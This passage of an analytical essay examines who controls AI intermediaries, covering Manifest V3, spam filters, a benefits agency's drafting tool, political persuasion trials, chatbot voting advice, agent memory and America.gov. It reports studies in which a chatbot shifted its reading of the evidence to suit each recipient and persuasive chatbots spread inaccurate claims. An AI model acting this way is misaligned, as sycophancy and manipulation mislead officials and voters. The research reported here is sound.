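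Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records that the company disabled the old extensions for all ordinary users by July 2025 and removed the last ones from its store on 31 August 2026. CyberInsider (2026) reports that uBlock Origin was among them. The full version of uBlock Origin still works in Firefox.

Most users may hardly have noticed the change. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, tested the old and new versions of four ad blockers on 114 websites and found no statistically significant difference in how many ads or trackers the two groups blocked. The new version of one blocker, Stands, stopped about 26 trackers per site instead of 20, but this was one of eight comparisons and could be due to chance. The tests used default settings and visited only home pages. They provide little evidence about people who write their own rules, or about how quickly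 a blocker can respond when advertisers change tactics, which was EFF's main worry.

Gamba and colleagues say in one place that Manifest V3 substantially reduced what ad blockers can do, and in another that developers disagree about how much. The experiment counts against the first claim but supports their broader argument. Ads mostly stayed blocked, but developers who used to decide how a blocker should work now have to ask Google.

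### Spam, feeds and portfolios

Spam filtering shows the same pattern more clearly. In the late 1990s, volunteers ran shared lists of addresses that sent spam. Any mail operator could subscribe, and listed senders could argue publicly for removal. The lists could be crude, sometimes blocking a whole region or internet provider because of a few offenders. From the mid-2000s, spammers used huge networks of hijacked home computers, and the big email providers responded with classifiers, which learned to recognise spam by analysing all their customers' messages.

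Spam filtering improved inboxes a great deal, but a charity whose newsletter goes to junk folders usually cannot find out why, and the main industry forum on the subject is closed to most senders. Likewise, a benefits agency could make fewer mistakes while claimants lose their last way to question the rule behind the mistakes that remain.

Platforms controlled recommender systems, which choose the videos and posts people see, from the start. Around 2011, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching over videos they clicked on. Watch time may be a better sign that people like a video, and it also creates more room for adverts. Users could not contest the choice in any organised way, because only YouTube could see which videos the system had considered. A 2022 European law requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not profile users' behaviour,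 but early audits found limited compliance.

A robo-adviser asks customers about their finances, puts them in a risk category and buys a matching portfolio. Audits found that some questions did not affect the category, and that two companies could put the same customer in the same category but buy very different portfolios. In 2018 European rules made companies disclose their criteria, but many kept their discretion through the wording of the questionnaire and the default investments. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to extend its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

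Gamba and colleagues call the overall tendency depoliticisation, meaning that a question people could argue about becomes a technical setting. They conclude that outsiders can mount an organised challenge only if they can learn enough without the company's cooperation, have infrastructure the company does not control, and have institutions where they can contest decisions.

| Technology | Outsiders can observe enough | Independent infrastructure | A place to contest decisions | Collective challenge |
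|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes | In Firefox, but no longer in Chrome | In the volunteer lists, but not in the coalition | Survives outside Chrome |
| Spam filters | At first | At first | At first, then a closed forum | Collapsed while inboxes improved |
| Robo-advisers | Since 2018, through regulation | Never | Through regulators | Reopened, then partly lost |
| Recommender systems | Never | Never | Never | Never formed |

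The most striking finding, that users' results can improve while their collective ability to challenge the rules collapses, therefore rests mainly on the spam example. The Chrome experiment is a weaker example because users' results stayed about the same.

### Other ways to explain the four histories

Spam filtering also looks like an arms race that better technology won. Gamba and colleagues reply that this technology relied on data only large providers had, which removed the basis for public challenge. Both accounts can be true, and Gamba and colleagues accept that their cases do not show whether inboxes could have improved without removing that basis. Some secrecy was probably unavoidable, since published criteria also help spammers, but this does not explain why the industry forum had to exclude legitimate senders.

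Google's explanation of Manifest V3 also has some support. Researchers found that people's browsers never used about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules in typical browsing, so there was waste to remove. The security argument seems weaker. EFF notes that Google planned to let extensions keep watching requests they could no longer block, so a malicious extension could still spy on its user. Critics also suspect Google's motives because it earned an estimated $239.5 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*. Google's motive matters less to the question of who had power than its ability to make the decision despite so much opposition.

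Perhaps users got what they preferred. This explains ad blocking fairly well, since Firefox was always available and most Chrome users had little reason to leave if their blockers still worked. It explains recommender systems poorly, because a browser extension can hide or reorder the videos that YouTube has already selected, but nobody outside YouTube can offer a different selection from everything on the site.

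Regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator, might explain why the SEC backed down, but it cannot explain all four histories because no regulator wrote the rules for Chrome extensions or spam classifiers.

Gamba and colleagues' explanation accounts for more than its rivals do, partly because they derived its three conditions from the same four cases it is meant to explain. They say they would revise it if they found a field where people easily regained control after losing it on every front, or where organised challenge lasted without the three conditions. Robo-advice is already a slight problem for the theory, because regulators reopened the argument even though customers never had independent infrastructure. A proper test would need fields that Gamba and colleagues have not yet studied.

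### The same model under three sets of control rights

The benefits office example can make the conditional view more precise. Suppose only the control rights change. The office uses the same model, with the same slant against people who quit over dangerous staffing, and 19 wrong refusals a day still get past the spot checks.

In the first arrangement, the vendor has all of them. It stores the claims data, it alone can see the system's full instructions, and it can replace the model whenever it likes. If it fears losing the contract, it will probably fix the slant once somebody complains. That fear should fade each year, however, as the agency comes to rely on the vendor's records. If the conditional view is right, refusals will jump when the vendor releases a new version, even though neither the law nor the claimants have changed, and the same jump should appear in other states that use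 the product.

Suppose the minister responsible for the agency, or the governor's appointee in an American state, holds all three rights. She can have the slant corrected in a day, but she may not want to. If each wrong refusal saves the state $4,000, then 19 a day would affect 4,750 people and save $19 million over 250 working days. In this case, we would expect mistakes that cost the state money to disappear faster than mistakes that save it money. We would also expect refusals to rise when the budget is tight or a new minister takes over, regardless of the vendor's release dates.

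In the last arrangement, claimants control the memory, so each can see, correct and copy what the system stores about her. An independent auditor can inspect the instructions, files and drafts, and can sort refusals by reason to spot the slant without waiting for an appeal. The legislature must approve any change to an instruction that affects who qualifies, such as the line about resignations. If the conditional view is right, mistakes in the state's favour should last no longer than mistakes in the claimants' favour, and sudden changes in refusals should follow a public vote.

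Dividing the rights also makes changes slower. If the auditor needs ten working days to find the problem and the legislature takes another sixty to vote, 1,330 people will get the wrong letter, at 19 a day. A well-meaning minister who knew about the slant could fix it overnight. If the auditor could suspend the instruction until the vote, only 190 people would be affected, but the auditor would then also have some power to change the rules.

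Shared control can last for centuries under the right conditions. Cosmos Institute describes farmers in eastern Spain who have managed shared irrigation water for close to a thousand years. Local associations monitor their own members, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities. These farmers use the water all the time and notice when someone takes too much. But most benefit claimants deal with the agency for only a few months, so a union or legal-aid group might have to monitor the system for them.

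If the slant lasted equally long under all three arrangements and refusals changed in the same way, the conditional view would be wrong about this office. Niu's view would seem more plausible, because the tool would be settling cases no matter who had rights over it.

Researchers could begin to test this view with existing cases by comparing how long mistakes last, and whom they tend to favor, in Nevada and Utah, which rely on vendors' tools, and in Colorado, which kept its claims data to itself. But states that insist on strong control rights may already be better run, so following one state before and after it changed its contract would be more convincing.

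### Whether centralised AI can serve democracy

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, doubts that any such arrangement would help much. He argues that large companies captured much of the early internet even though it was decentralised and anyone could publish, build or leave without asking permission. Today's most powerful AI systems start out centralised, expensive and opaque, so he thinks they are even less likely to avoid the same capture. He puts the probability that AI will on balance enable democracy rather than threaten it at "effectively zero".

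Ad blockers' filter lists were open, but most people used them inside a browser that one company controlled. The openness of the lists did not protect people from that company's decisions about the browser. This is a good reason to want rights to challenge decisions at every level, including the browser or the cloud service, but it does not show that such rights would fail.

Centralised institutions can also serve democracy. Courts and tax offices are centralised, and so was the benefits agency before it bought any AI. Democracies have controlled such institutions through appeals, auditors and elections, without breaking them up. Komaitis accepts that open-source models and tools that run locally can give users more control, though he considers them exceptions. They need not be exceptions in routine government work, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

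His point about dependence is stronger. He fears that people who let AI supply their judgement and their words may gradually lose the ability to dissent. The care worker might then have every right to inspect her file but never think to do so, and dividing the control rights would not solve this. The recent rise in British benefit appeals is somewhat reassuring, because people are objecting more, possibly with AI's help. But filing an appeal that an agent suggested and wrote is weak evidence of independent judgement.

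### Who gets to assign the rights

The minister who would gain from holding all three rights may also negotiate the contract. Schneier told Jacobsen that powerful people use their power to get laws that protect it further, and Sanders said in the same interview that "diffusion is harder" than concentration. If people who already have power always assign the control rights to themselves, the fourth view becomes a version of the second.

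Several cases support this view. Google decided what extensions could do in Chrome, American financial firms defeated the SEC's proposal, and Senator Neal's bill to increase oversight of Nevada's AI failed. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a government agency build and run a public model to compete with private ones. This would weaken the vendor, but it could transfer the vendor's control rights to the minister unless someone else could inspect the model and set its rules.

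However, a minister has reason to keep control rights from the vendor, and the legislature has reason to keep them from the minister. A minister who expects to lose the next election may want a strong auditor to watch her successor. Colorado could insist on keeping its claims data because it was the customer, and the European Union has imposed rules on companies far larger than most suppliers of benefits software. Divided control therefore seems most likely where no single party dominates, which is also where it is least needed.

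Timing also matters. Gamba and colleagues find that the conditions for challenging a winning system are very hard to restore, because that system replaces whatever a rival would have needed. Volunteers had run EasyList for five years before the first commercial settlement, and the spam blocklists for eight before the closed forum appeared. The companies behind the main protocol for connecting AI agents to other software set up its governing body in about a year. An agency will probably get the best terms before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale and the referees can still write a ruling without the tool.

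## How far AI advice changes what officials and voters decide

Control over an AI drafting tool gives someone political power only if the drafts change rulings. If a referee would decide every case the same way without a draft, whoever writes the tool's system prompt controls little more than the wording of the ruling. Likewise, a company whose chatbot explains party programmes gains political power only if some people vote differently after using it.

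Researchers have run large trials of chatbots that try to change people's political views. They know much less about what happens when an official reads an AI's summary or signs its draft, which is what would decide the care worker's claim.

### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot on their minds. A referee with a quota to meet seems likely to skip them too.

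In 2023 the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments on whether automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, occurs in government. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the experiment gave no sign of automation bias.

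A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. It again made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When they repeated the work with Dutch civil servants, they found neither bias. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

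In the experiment *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They similarly trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

These results count somewhat against the idea that officials approve whatever a machine recommends. But everyone in the experiments could compare the advice with contradictory evidence or with professional experience of similar situations. The care worker's referee may not be able to do that. If the summary leaves out the manager's email about gaps in the night rota, she has no contradictory evidence, and her intuition may come from the summary. The experiments are therefore better evidence about tools that give officials a bad recommendation on a file they have read than about tools that summarize the file for them.

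Language models also give advice on a wider range of subjects than the older systems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that they advise in the same voice across many fields, and that users who can't check claims in a particular field can hardly judge whether the advice is valid. A police officer who has patrolled a district for years can tell when a crime forecast looks odd, but an official who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law may not notice anything wrong.

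### What ministers ask chatbots

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses AI chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, asked his ministry for his prompts, it replied that he had not used any chatbots in his capacity as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* also reports that the British government released seven prompts by its then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, but rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

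AI use by less senior officials is easier to document. The British government had its own chatbot, Redbox, which could research a topic and summarise documents. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because departments could get Microsoft's Copilot for free.

AlgorithmWatch had no real prompts to study, so it wrote some that officials might plausibly use and looked at how small changes affected the answers. In one test, a policy analyst needed replies to two politicians about regulating AI. The reply to the centre-left politician's office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the centre-right politician's office said it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. Both replies stated medium confidence.

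The result is striking because both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. But the emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test shows that a model can adjust its assessment of the evidence to what the reader seems to want, but not that a politician's name alone is enough to cause this. AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes sometimes had no such effect, and that the tests were too small to show how often the effect occurs.

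Another test changed only the source to which an argument for nuclear power was attributed. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a research institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model judged it implausible that the foundation would say this. There was some reason to doubt the attribution, but the argument was the same, and many people would find it more convincing from a former opponent. An official who checked the answer for factual errors would probably not have noticed that the attribution had affected the rating.

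None of this shows that a chatbot changed a government's decision. The best-known possible case is the American tariff list of April 2025, which observers traced to a formula that several chatbots suggest for fixing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch accepts that the connection between the chatbots and the tariffs cannot be proved.

Together with the Dutch experiments, the tests suggest that sycophancy may change few decisions directly but make officials more confident in those they were already leaning towards, where a human adviser might have objected.

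### Persuasion on purpose

Researchers can measure deliberate persuasion much more precisely, because they can choose the chatbot's goal and ask people for their views before and after the conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study, published in Nature in December 2025, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris version had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

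*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

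| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching made the debaters use more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 humans whose individual results Hackenburg and colleagues estimated did better than the AI's average.

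The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the experiments the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well.

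Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes a 2025 paper in Science in which the chatbots that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

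By contrast, the popular fear that AI will manipulate people through messages tailored to their personality has mixed support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, but also Hackenburg's earlier work, which found only small effects.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more. This is impressive, but giving up part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing one's vote.

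All these effects come from trials that paid people to take part in a long conversation. A voter who gets an unwanted political message can delete it after the first line. The trials therefore show how persuasive AI can be when people give it their attention, and real campaigns will usually get less attention.

### Fading effects and rival persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

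A party that wants to win in November would therefore gain little from a single conversation with each voter in February. It could talk to voters repeatedly, but the trials do not show whether repeated conversations increase the effect or just annoy people.

It matters much less whether AI's influence on officials fades, because a draft only has to influence a referee until she signs it. Its effect on the claimant may last for years. Similarly, if someone asks a chatbot for advice on the morning of an election, the advice only has to influence them until they vote.

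People in the trials also heard from only one persuader at a time. In a real campaign they hear from several, and two equally good AI persuaders might largely cancel each other out. Reach could then matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose one party talks to 30% of voters and moves each of them 2 points its way, while its rival talks to 10% and moves each of them 4 points the other way. The average shift across all voters is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 points toward the first party, even though its AI is half as persuasive. This assumes that opposing shifts add up, which trials with a single persuader cannot confirm.

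### Summaries, suggestions and framing

People usually consult an AI intermediary to get something done. The care worker's referee wants a summary, and a voter may want to know a party's position on housing. The AI can influence them without arguing for anything, through the facts it leaves out, the word it uses for a policy or the document it ranks first. People may not notice an omission, which can make it harder to guard against than an argument.

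In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Posts written with the assistant tended to favor that side. The writers' own opinions had also shifted that way in a survey afterwards, which suggests they hadn't just accepted convenient text.

Researchers at the University of Washington then tested slanted chatbots on 299 Republicans and Democrats, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. They secretly added instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything a participant typed. Participants discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage and tended to move towards the chatbot's side. The researchers chose these topics because few people have firm views on them, so one should expect smaller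 shifts on abortion or immigration. Still, obscure topics are a fair model of much government work, since a referee, for example, probably has no strong prior opinion about what counts as adequate staffing in a care home.

Later studies used subtler influences. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot to help decide whether to change American defence spending. Chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values significantly changed the budgets people chose, compared with a neutral chatbot, without using misinformation or open partisanship.

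Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested conditions closest to everyday use. They had 1,912 people read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests in the United States, written either by OpenAI's GPT-4o or by Wikipedia's editors. The model's summaries influenced readers' opinions even when they were accurate and it had not been told to persuade anyone. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) calls the effects modest but says they could compound as people rely on chatbots more.

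Such influence is harder to measure than deliberate persuasion, partly because it is smaller. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many participants. It is also hard to say what a neutral summary would look like. Wikipedia's editors make choices too, so a difference between the two summaries shows that wording matters but not which one is slanted. The evidence is much better for deliberate persuasion, although the summaries and drafts that officials use resemble the unintended kind of influence.

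### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voting advice falls between the two, because people ask for a recommendation but don't expect campaigning. Many Dutch voters use websites such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which compare users' answers to policy questions with the parties' positions. *AP warns* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with these sites before the October 2025 election.

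The chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The two parties were the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) describes voters on either side being "hoovered up" by the larger party on that side. According to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), the chatbots almost never named some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when the user's answers exactly matched that party's positions.

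This is good evidence that the chatbots gave bad advice, but the authority did not measure whether anyone followed it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reported a survey at the time which suggests that about one in ten people would ask AI how to vote. The two parties that the chatbots put first most often both lost seats in the election. The centrist D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes.

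It beat the PVV by fewer than 30,000 votes, however, so small effects could matter. Suppose 10 million people vote, one in ten asks a chatbot, and one in a hundred of those switches from one leading party to the other because of the answer. Those 10,000 voters would change the gap between the parties by 20,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other.

The biases of ten thousand human advisers would partly cancel out, but a shared model repeats its mistakes for everyone who uses it, as in the example of the five offices. The four Dutch chatbots came from different developers and still favoured the same two parties, so choosing a different chatbot would not have protected voters much.

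### Whose power persuasion adds to

The trials partly support the view that owners gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich companies, campaigns and states could use persuasive AI to replace the professionals they now employ. They add that if every campaign had equally good AI, power could go to the suppliers, which can decide which positions their models argue for. This would take little work, as the hidden instructions in the University of Washington's study show. But an effect that shrinks to about 2 points within months is a poor basis for permanent control, unless the owner also controls what people read every day.

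Citizens could gain as well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with better-funded rivals. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes similar hopes and fears from their earlier work, including a warning that people with little computing power could train highly persuasive models to promote extreme causes. The care worker might benefit less than a charity, because her referee has to check the claims in an appeal, and thirty-seven claims could be worse than three good ones if some are false.

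The evidence for the view that power moves to the systems that prepare decisions is incomplete. The Dutch experiments suggest that officials resist advice that conflicts with their own information, and under the formula for real authority, the official also decides when she knows the case. The important case is an official who gets most of her information from the tool, and the studies with summaries suggest that it would influence her at least a little.

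The evidence fits the conditional view fairly well. Researchers could move people towards Harris or Trump by changing a chatbot's instructions, and could remove AI's advantage over debaters by limiting the length and speed of its messages. Whoever can set such instructions and limits therefore has some control over AI's effect. But the researchers held all the control rights in these experiments, so the results do not show what happens when an agency, a vendor and a legislature share those rights.

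### An experiment with real rulings

A benefits agency could answer much of this with a field experiment, but no agency appears to have published one. The agency would randomly divide each referee's cases into two groups. In one group, the referee would see the AI draft first, as in Nevada. In the other, she would read the file and record a provisional decision with her reasons before seeing the draft. Experienced referees would later read a sample of the files in full, without knowing which group each came from.

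If final rulings matched the draft more often in the first group, the draft would be changing decisions. The rereading would show whether the changes were improvements. Dividing each referee's cases between the groups would keep a few unusually generous referees from distorting the comparison.

The agency could also test how much power the author of the system prompt has by putting the claimant's evidence first in half the drafts and the employer's first in the other half. Deliberately slanting drafts against claimants would be unethical, but varying the order seems acceptable because the agency has to choose some order anyway and neither is obviously better.

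The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. If about half of claims succeed, a standard rule of thumb for the number in each group is

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²,

where d is the difference in the success rate that the agency wants to be able to detect. For a difference of five percentage points, this gives 1,600 cases in each group, or less than seven days' work for an office with 500 drafts a day. For one percentage point, it gives 40,000 in each group, which would take 160 working days. That may sound like a lot of effort for one percentage point, but in an office that issues 125,000 rulings a year it would mean a different result for 1,250 people.

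The agency should repeat the experiment a year or two later with the same referees and some new ones. If Hartzog and Silbey are right about the loss of expertise, rulings would follow the draft more closely the second time, especially those by referees who had never worked without such drafts.

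## Who holds the memory

The referees most exposed to a drafting tool's influence get most of their information from it, and what it shows them depends on what it has stored. The care worker also relies on stored information. Her agent can detect that her remark about staffing is missing only because it kept a copy of what she filed.

### What an AI intermediary stores

Some entries in a personal agent's memory are preferences the user stated, such as "contact me by email". Others are traits the software inferred. If the care worker asked about payday loans, for instance, it may have recorded that she is short of money. The agent can also store past dealings, including her letters and the agency's replies, and a log of its own actions, such as when it submitted her claim. An institution-side system can also store all of this about her, along with rulings in other people's cases.

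The software keeps these entries in files or a database on the provider's servers, the agency's servers or the user's own device. It searches them before each answer, much as it searches a claim file. A stored entry that the search misses has no effect on the answer.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM, explains how this can happen. It distinguishes episodic memory (what happened during a task), semantic memory (stable facts) and procedural memory (how to do a recurring job). If one search covers all three, the bulkiest kind crowds out the rest. In the report's example, a programmer once told a coding agent always to use a particular version of Java. Months later, a week of detailed activity logs fills the search results and the instruction stops appearing. Similarly, if the care worker told her agent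 in March that her manager had admitted the rota was unsafe, logs of 200 job applications since then could bury that record.

Jayaram and colleagues note that an agent, its user, other agents and an organisation's managers may all write to the agent's memory, and that storing their entries does not settle which one takes precedence. Suppose a manager at the benefits agency enters "a resignation needs a documented safety complaint", and a referee later adds that an email to a supervisor counts as one. If the software keeps both entries, the draft may depend on which one the search finds.

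### Old rulings and private facts

Suppose the agency has an archive of 1,000 rulings on claims from people who quit over staffing. Referees denied the first 950 claims and allowed the latest 50 after a court told the agency to read "good reason" more generously. If the tool retrieves ten rulings for each draft, and old and new ones match equally well, the chance that all ten are old is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. In that case, the draft would present the old reading as settled law. The agency could avoid this by excluding overruled decisions from the search, but only if someone who can change the search settings also knows about the court's decision.

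Complaints can disappear in the same way. If the agency stores each one only in the complainant's file, the tool will draft its hundredth reply about unsafe staffing as if nobody had raised the subject before.

Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, argues that AI gives the past itself power over the present. Training data are what remains of past events, so when a model reads an X-ray or edits an essay, he thinks the past is acting through it. He particularly worries about law, where relying on AI would let earlier generations dominate the present one, whatever the effect on justice. But courts have always followed precedent, and an agency can choose which rulings its tool searches. His argument seems stronger for what a model learned in training, which an agency can't easily inspect or remove.

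Memory can also let one side in a dispute know more than the other. Suppose the care worker's old employer owes her $3,000 in overtime, but she would settle for $1,200 because her rent is due on Friday. Her agent may have a record of how little she would accept and why. If the employer learned this, perhaps through a company that supplies agents to both sides, it could offer $1,200 and save $1,800.

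Information can cause trouble even if it never leaves the agent. Verhulst and Singh warn in *The Context Loop* about merging data from different parts of a person's life into a single memory. They cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that privacy depends on information flowing in ways that suit the setting. For example, the care worker might ask her agent about back pain in April and have it fill in her benefits claim in May. American states generally require claimants to be able to work, and an agent that mentioned the pain could lead the state to deny a valid claim by someone fit for most jobs. But an agent that kept health, work and money strictly apart would be less useful, so many people will probably accept the risk.

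### Personal agents and the cost of leaving

In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun names six personal agents from large companies. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet and SpaceX's Grok Bot arrived within a few months of one another in 2026, joining Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. The agents can send emails, buy things and make reservations.

Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, observes that language models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks. A company that can't keep customers by having the best model may still keep them with an agent that stores their preferences, has deals with their favourite brands and connects to their bank, calendar and email.

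Suppose the care worker has used one agent for a year, and teaching a new one would take time that she values at $300. A rival agent would be worth $10 a month more to her. Over two years that comes to $240, less than the $300 switching cost, so she stays. If she always looks two years ahead, her provider can let its service fall behind the rival's by up to $12.50 a month ($300/24) before she leaves. If a good import tool cut the switching cost to $120, the limit would be $5 a month.

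A consumer problem can become a political one because the same margin also protects terms other than price, such as what the provider does with her records or how hard the agent presses an appeal against an agency that is also the provider's customer.

Von Thun's opinion article gives no figures on how many people stay with an agent because of its memory, and he accepts that the market is still competitive. Bundling may be a bigger obstacle to rivals than memory. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Someone who has never used an agent has no memory to lose, but would probably try the one that came with her phone. Von Thun's remedies therefore go beyond portability. He wants rules against companies favouring their own agents, a requirement that services work together, a ban on invasive surveillance and a duty on agents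 to serve their users' interests.

### What America.gov stores

On 29 September 2026 the American government launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. According to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*, it draws on about 29,000 government websites and, for now, directs people to the right service. Joe Gebbia, who leads the project, has said it runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026) confirms Google's role and mentions helping 100 million people.

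People will later be able to complete some transactions on the site. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026), Medicare enrolment and passport renewal should be available before the end of 2026, but Gebbia told the launch audience that such features would come in 2027. The president's executive order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and sensitive military and intelligence services.

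As launched, the site stores very little about individuals. Infobae's *Trump firmó la orden que obliga a todas las agencias a integrarse* (2026) reports that visitors need no account, and that Trump said the conversation disappears when they leave. According to the site's privacy notice, quoted by FedScoop, the AI providers do not retain questions or answers, but the site may use a visitor's approximate location and keep an answer for up to two hours. It files the answer under a hash, a short code calculated from the question, so it can reuse the answer if someone types the same question.

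A question is hard to recover from its hash, but a stored answer about replacing a lost green card makes the question fairly obvious, though it would not reveal who asked. The White House did not immediately answer FedScoop's requests for details of the contracts and privacy protections, so for now the public has to trust the notice.

More information will flow once people sign in. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* summarises the order, under which agencies keep custody of their own records and the government does not intend to create a central system of records about individuals. But agencies must send usage and performance data to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the government, and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. OMB can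 add or remove services by memorandum, and its detailed instructions are due within 90 days. The summary warns that putting many agencies behind one interface still raises questions under the Privacy Act of 1974.

The White House's August memorandum, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), makes Login.gov the universal way to access public services online. Agencies have two years to offer it on a wide range of websites and can still use commercial alternatives, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026). GSA presents the change as replacing many passwords with a single secure account, which is convenient. But a sign-on service normally has data on which services each person uses and when, even if it never handles the forms.

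The rules with the largest effect on who shares data came earlier, in the White House's March 2025 order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. According to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, the order directs agency heads to secure unrestricted federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even when a third party holds the data. It also gives the Secretary of Labor access to all unemployment data and payment records. Those records could include the care worker's claim, although she filed it with her state and has never visited America.gov.

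There are good reasons for some of this sharing. A state can't tell from its own files that someone is using a stolen identity to file claims in three other states. But a promise that each agency will keep custody of its records protects people less than it seems to, because an official who can search every agency's records doesn't need them in one database.

America.gov also shows that an official record can embarrass the president. Business Today's *Trump's America.gov goes live* describes Associated Press tests in which the chatbot reported that official sources do not show that fraud changed the 2020 election result, and cited the constitutional limit on a third term. Many officials wrote those sources over many years, and Trump could not change them all at once. However, Gebbia says the chatbot has immediate access to changes on government websites. An official who rewrites a page could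 therefore change what millions of people hear the same day, and few of them would know the page had changed.

### Doot and agents on a person's own device
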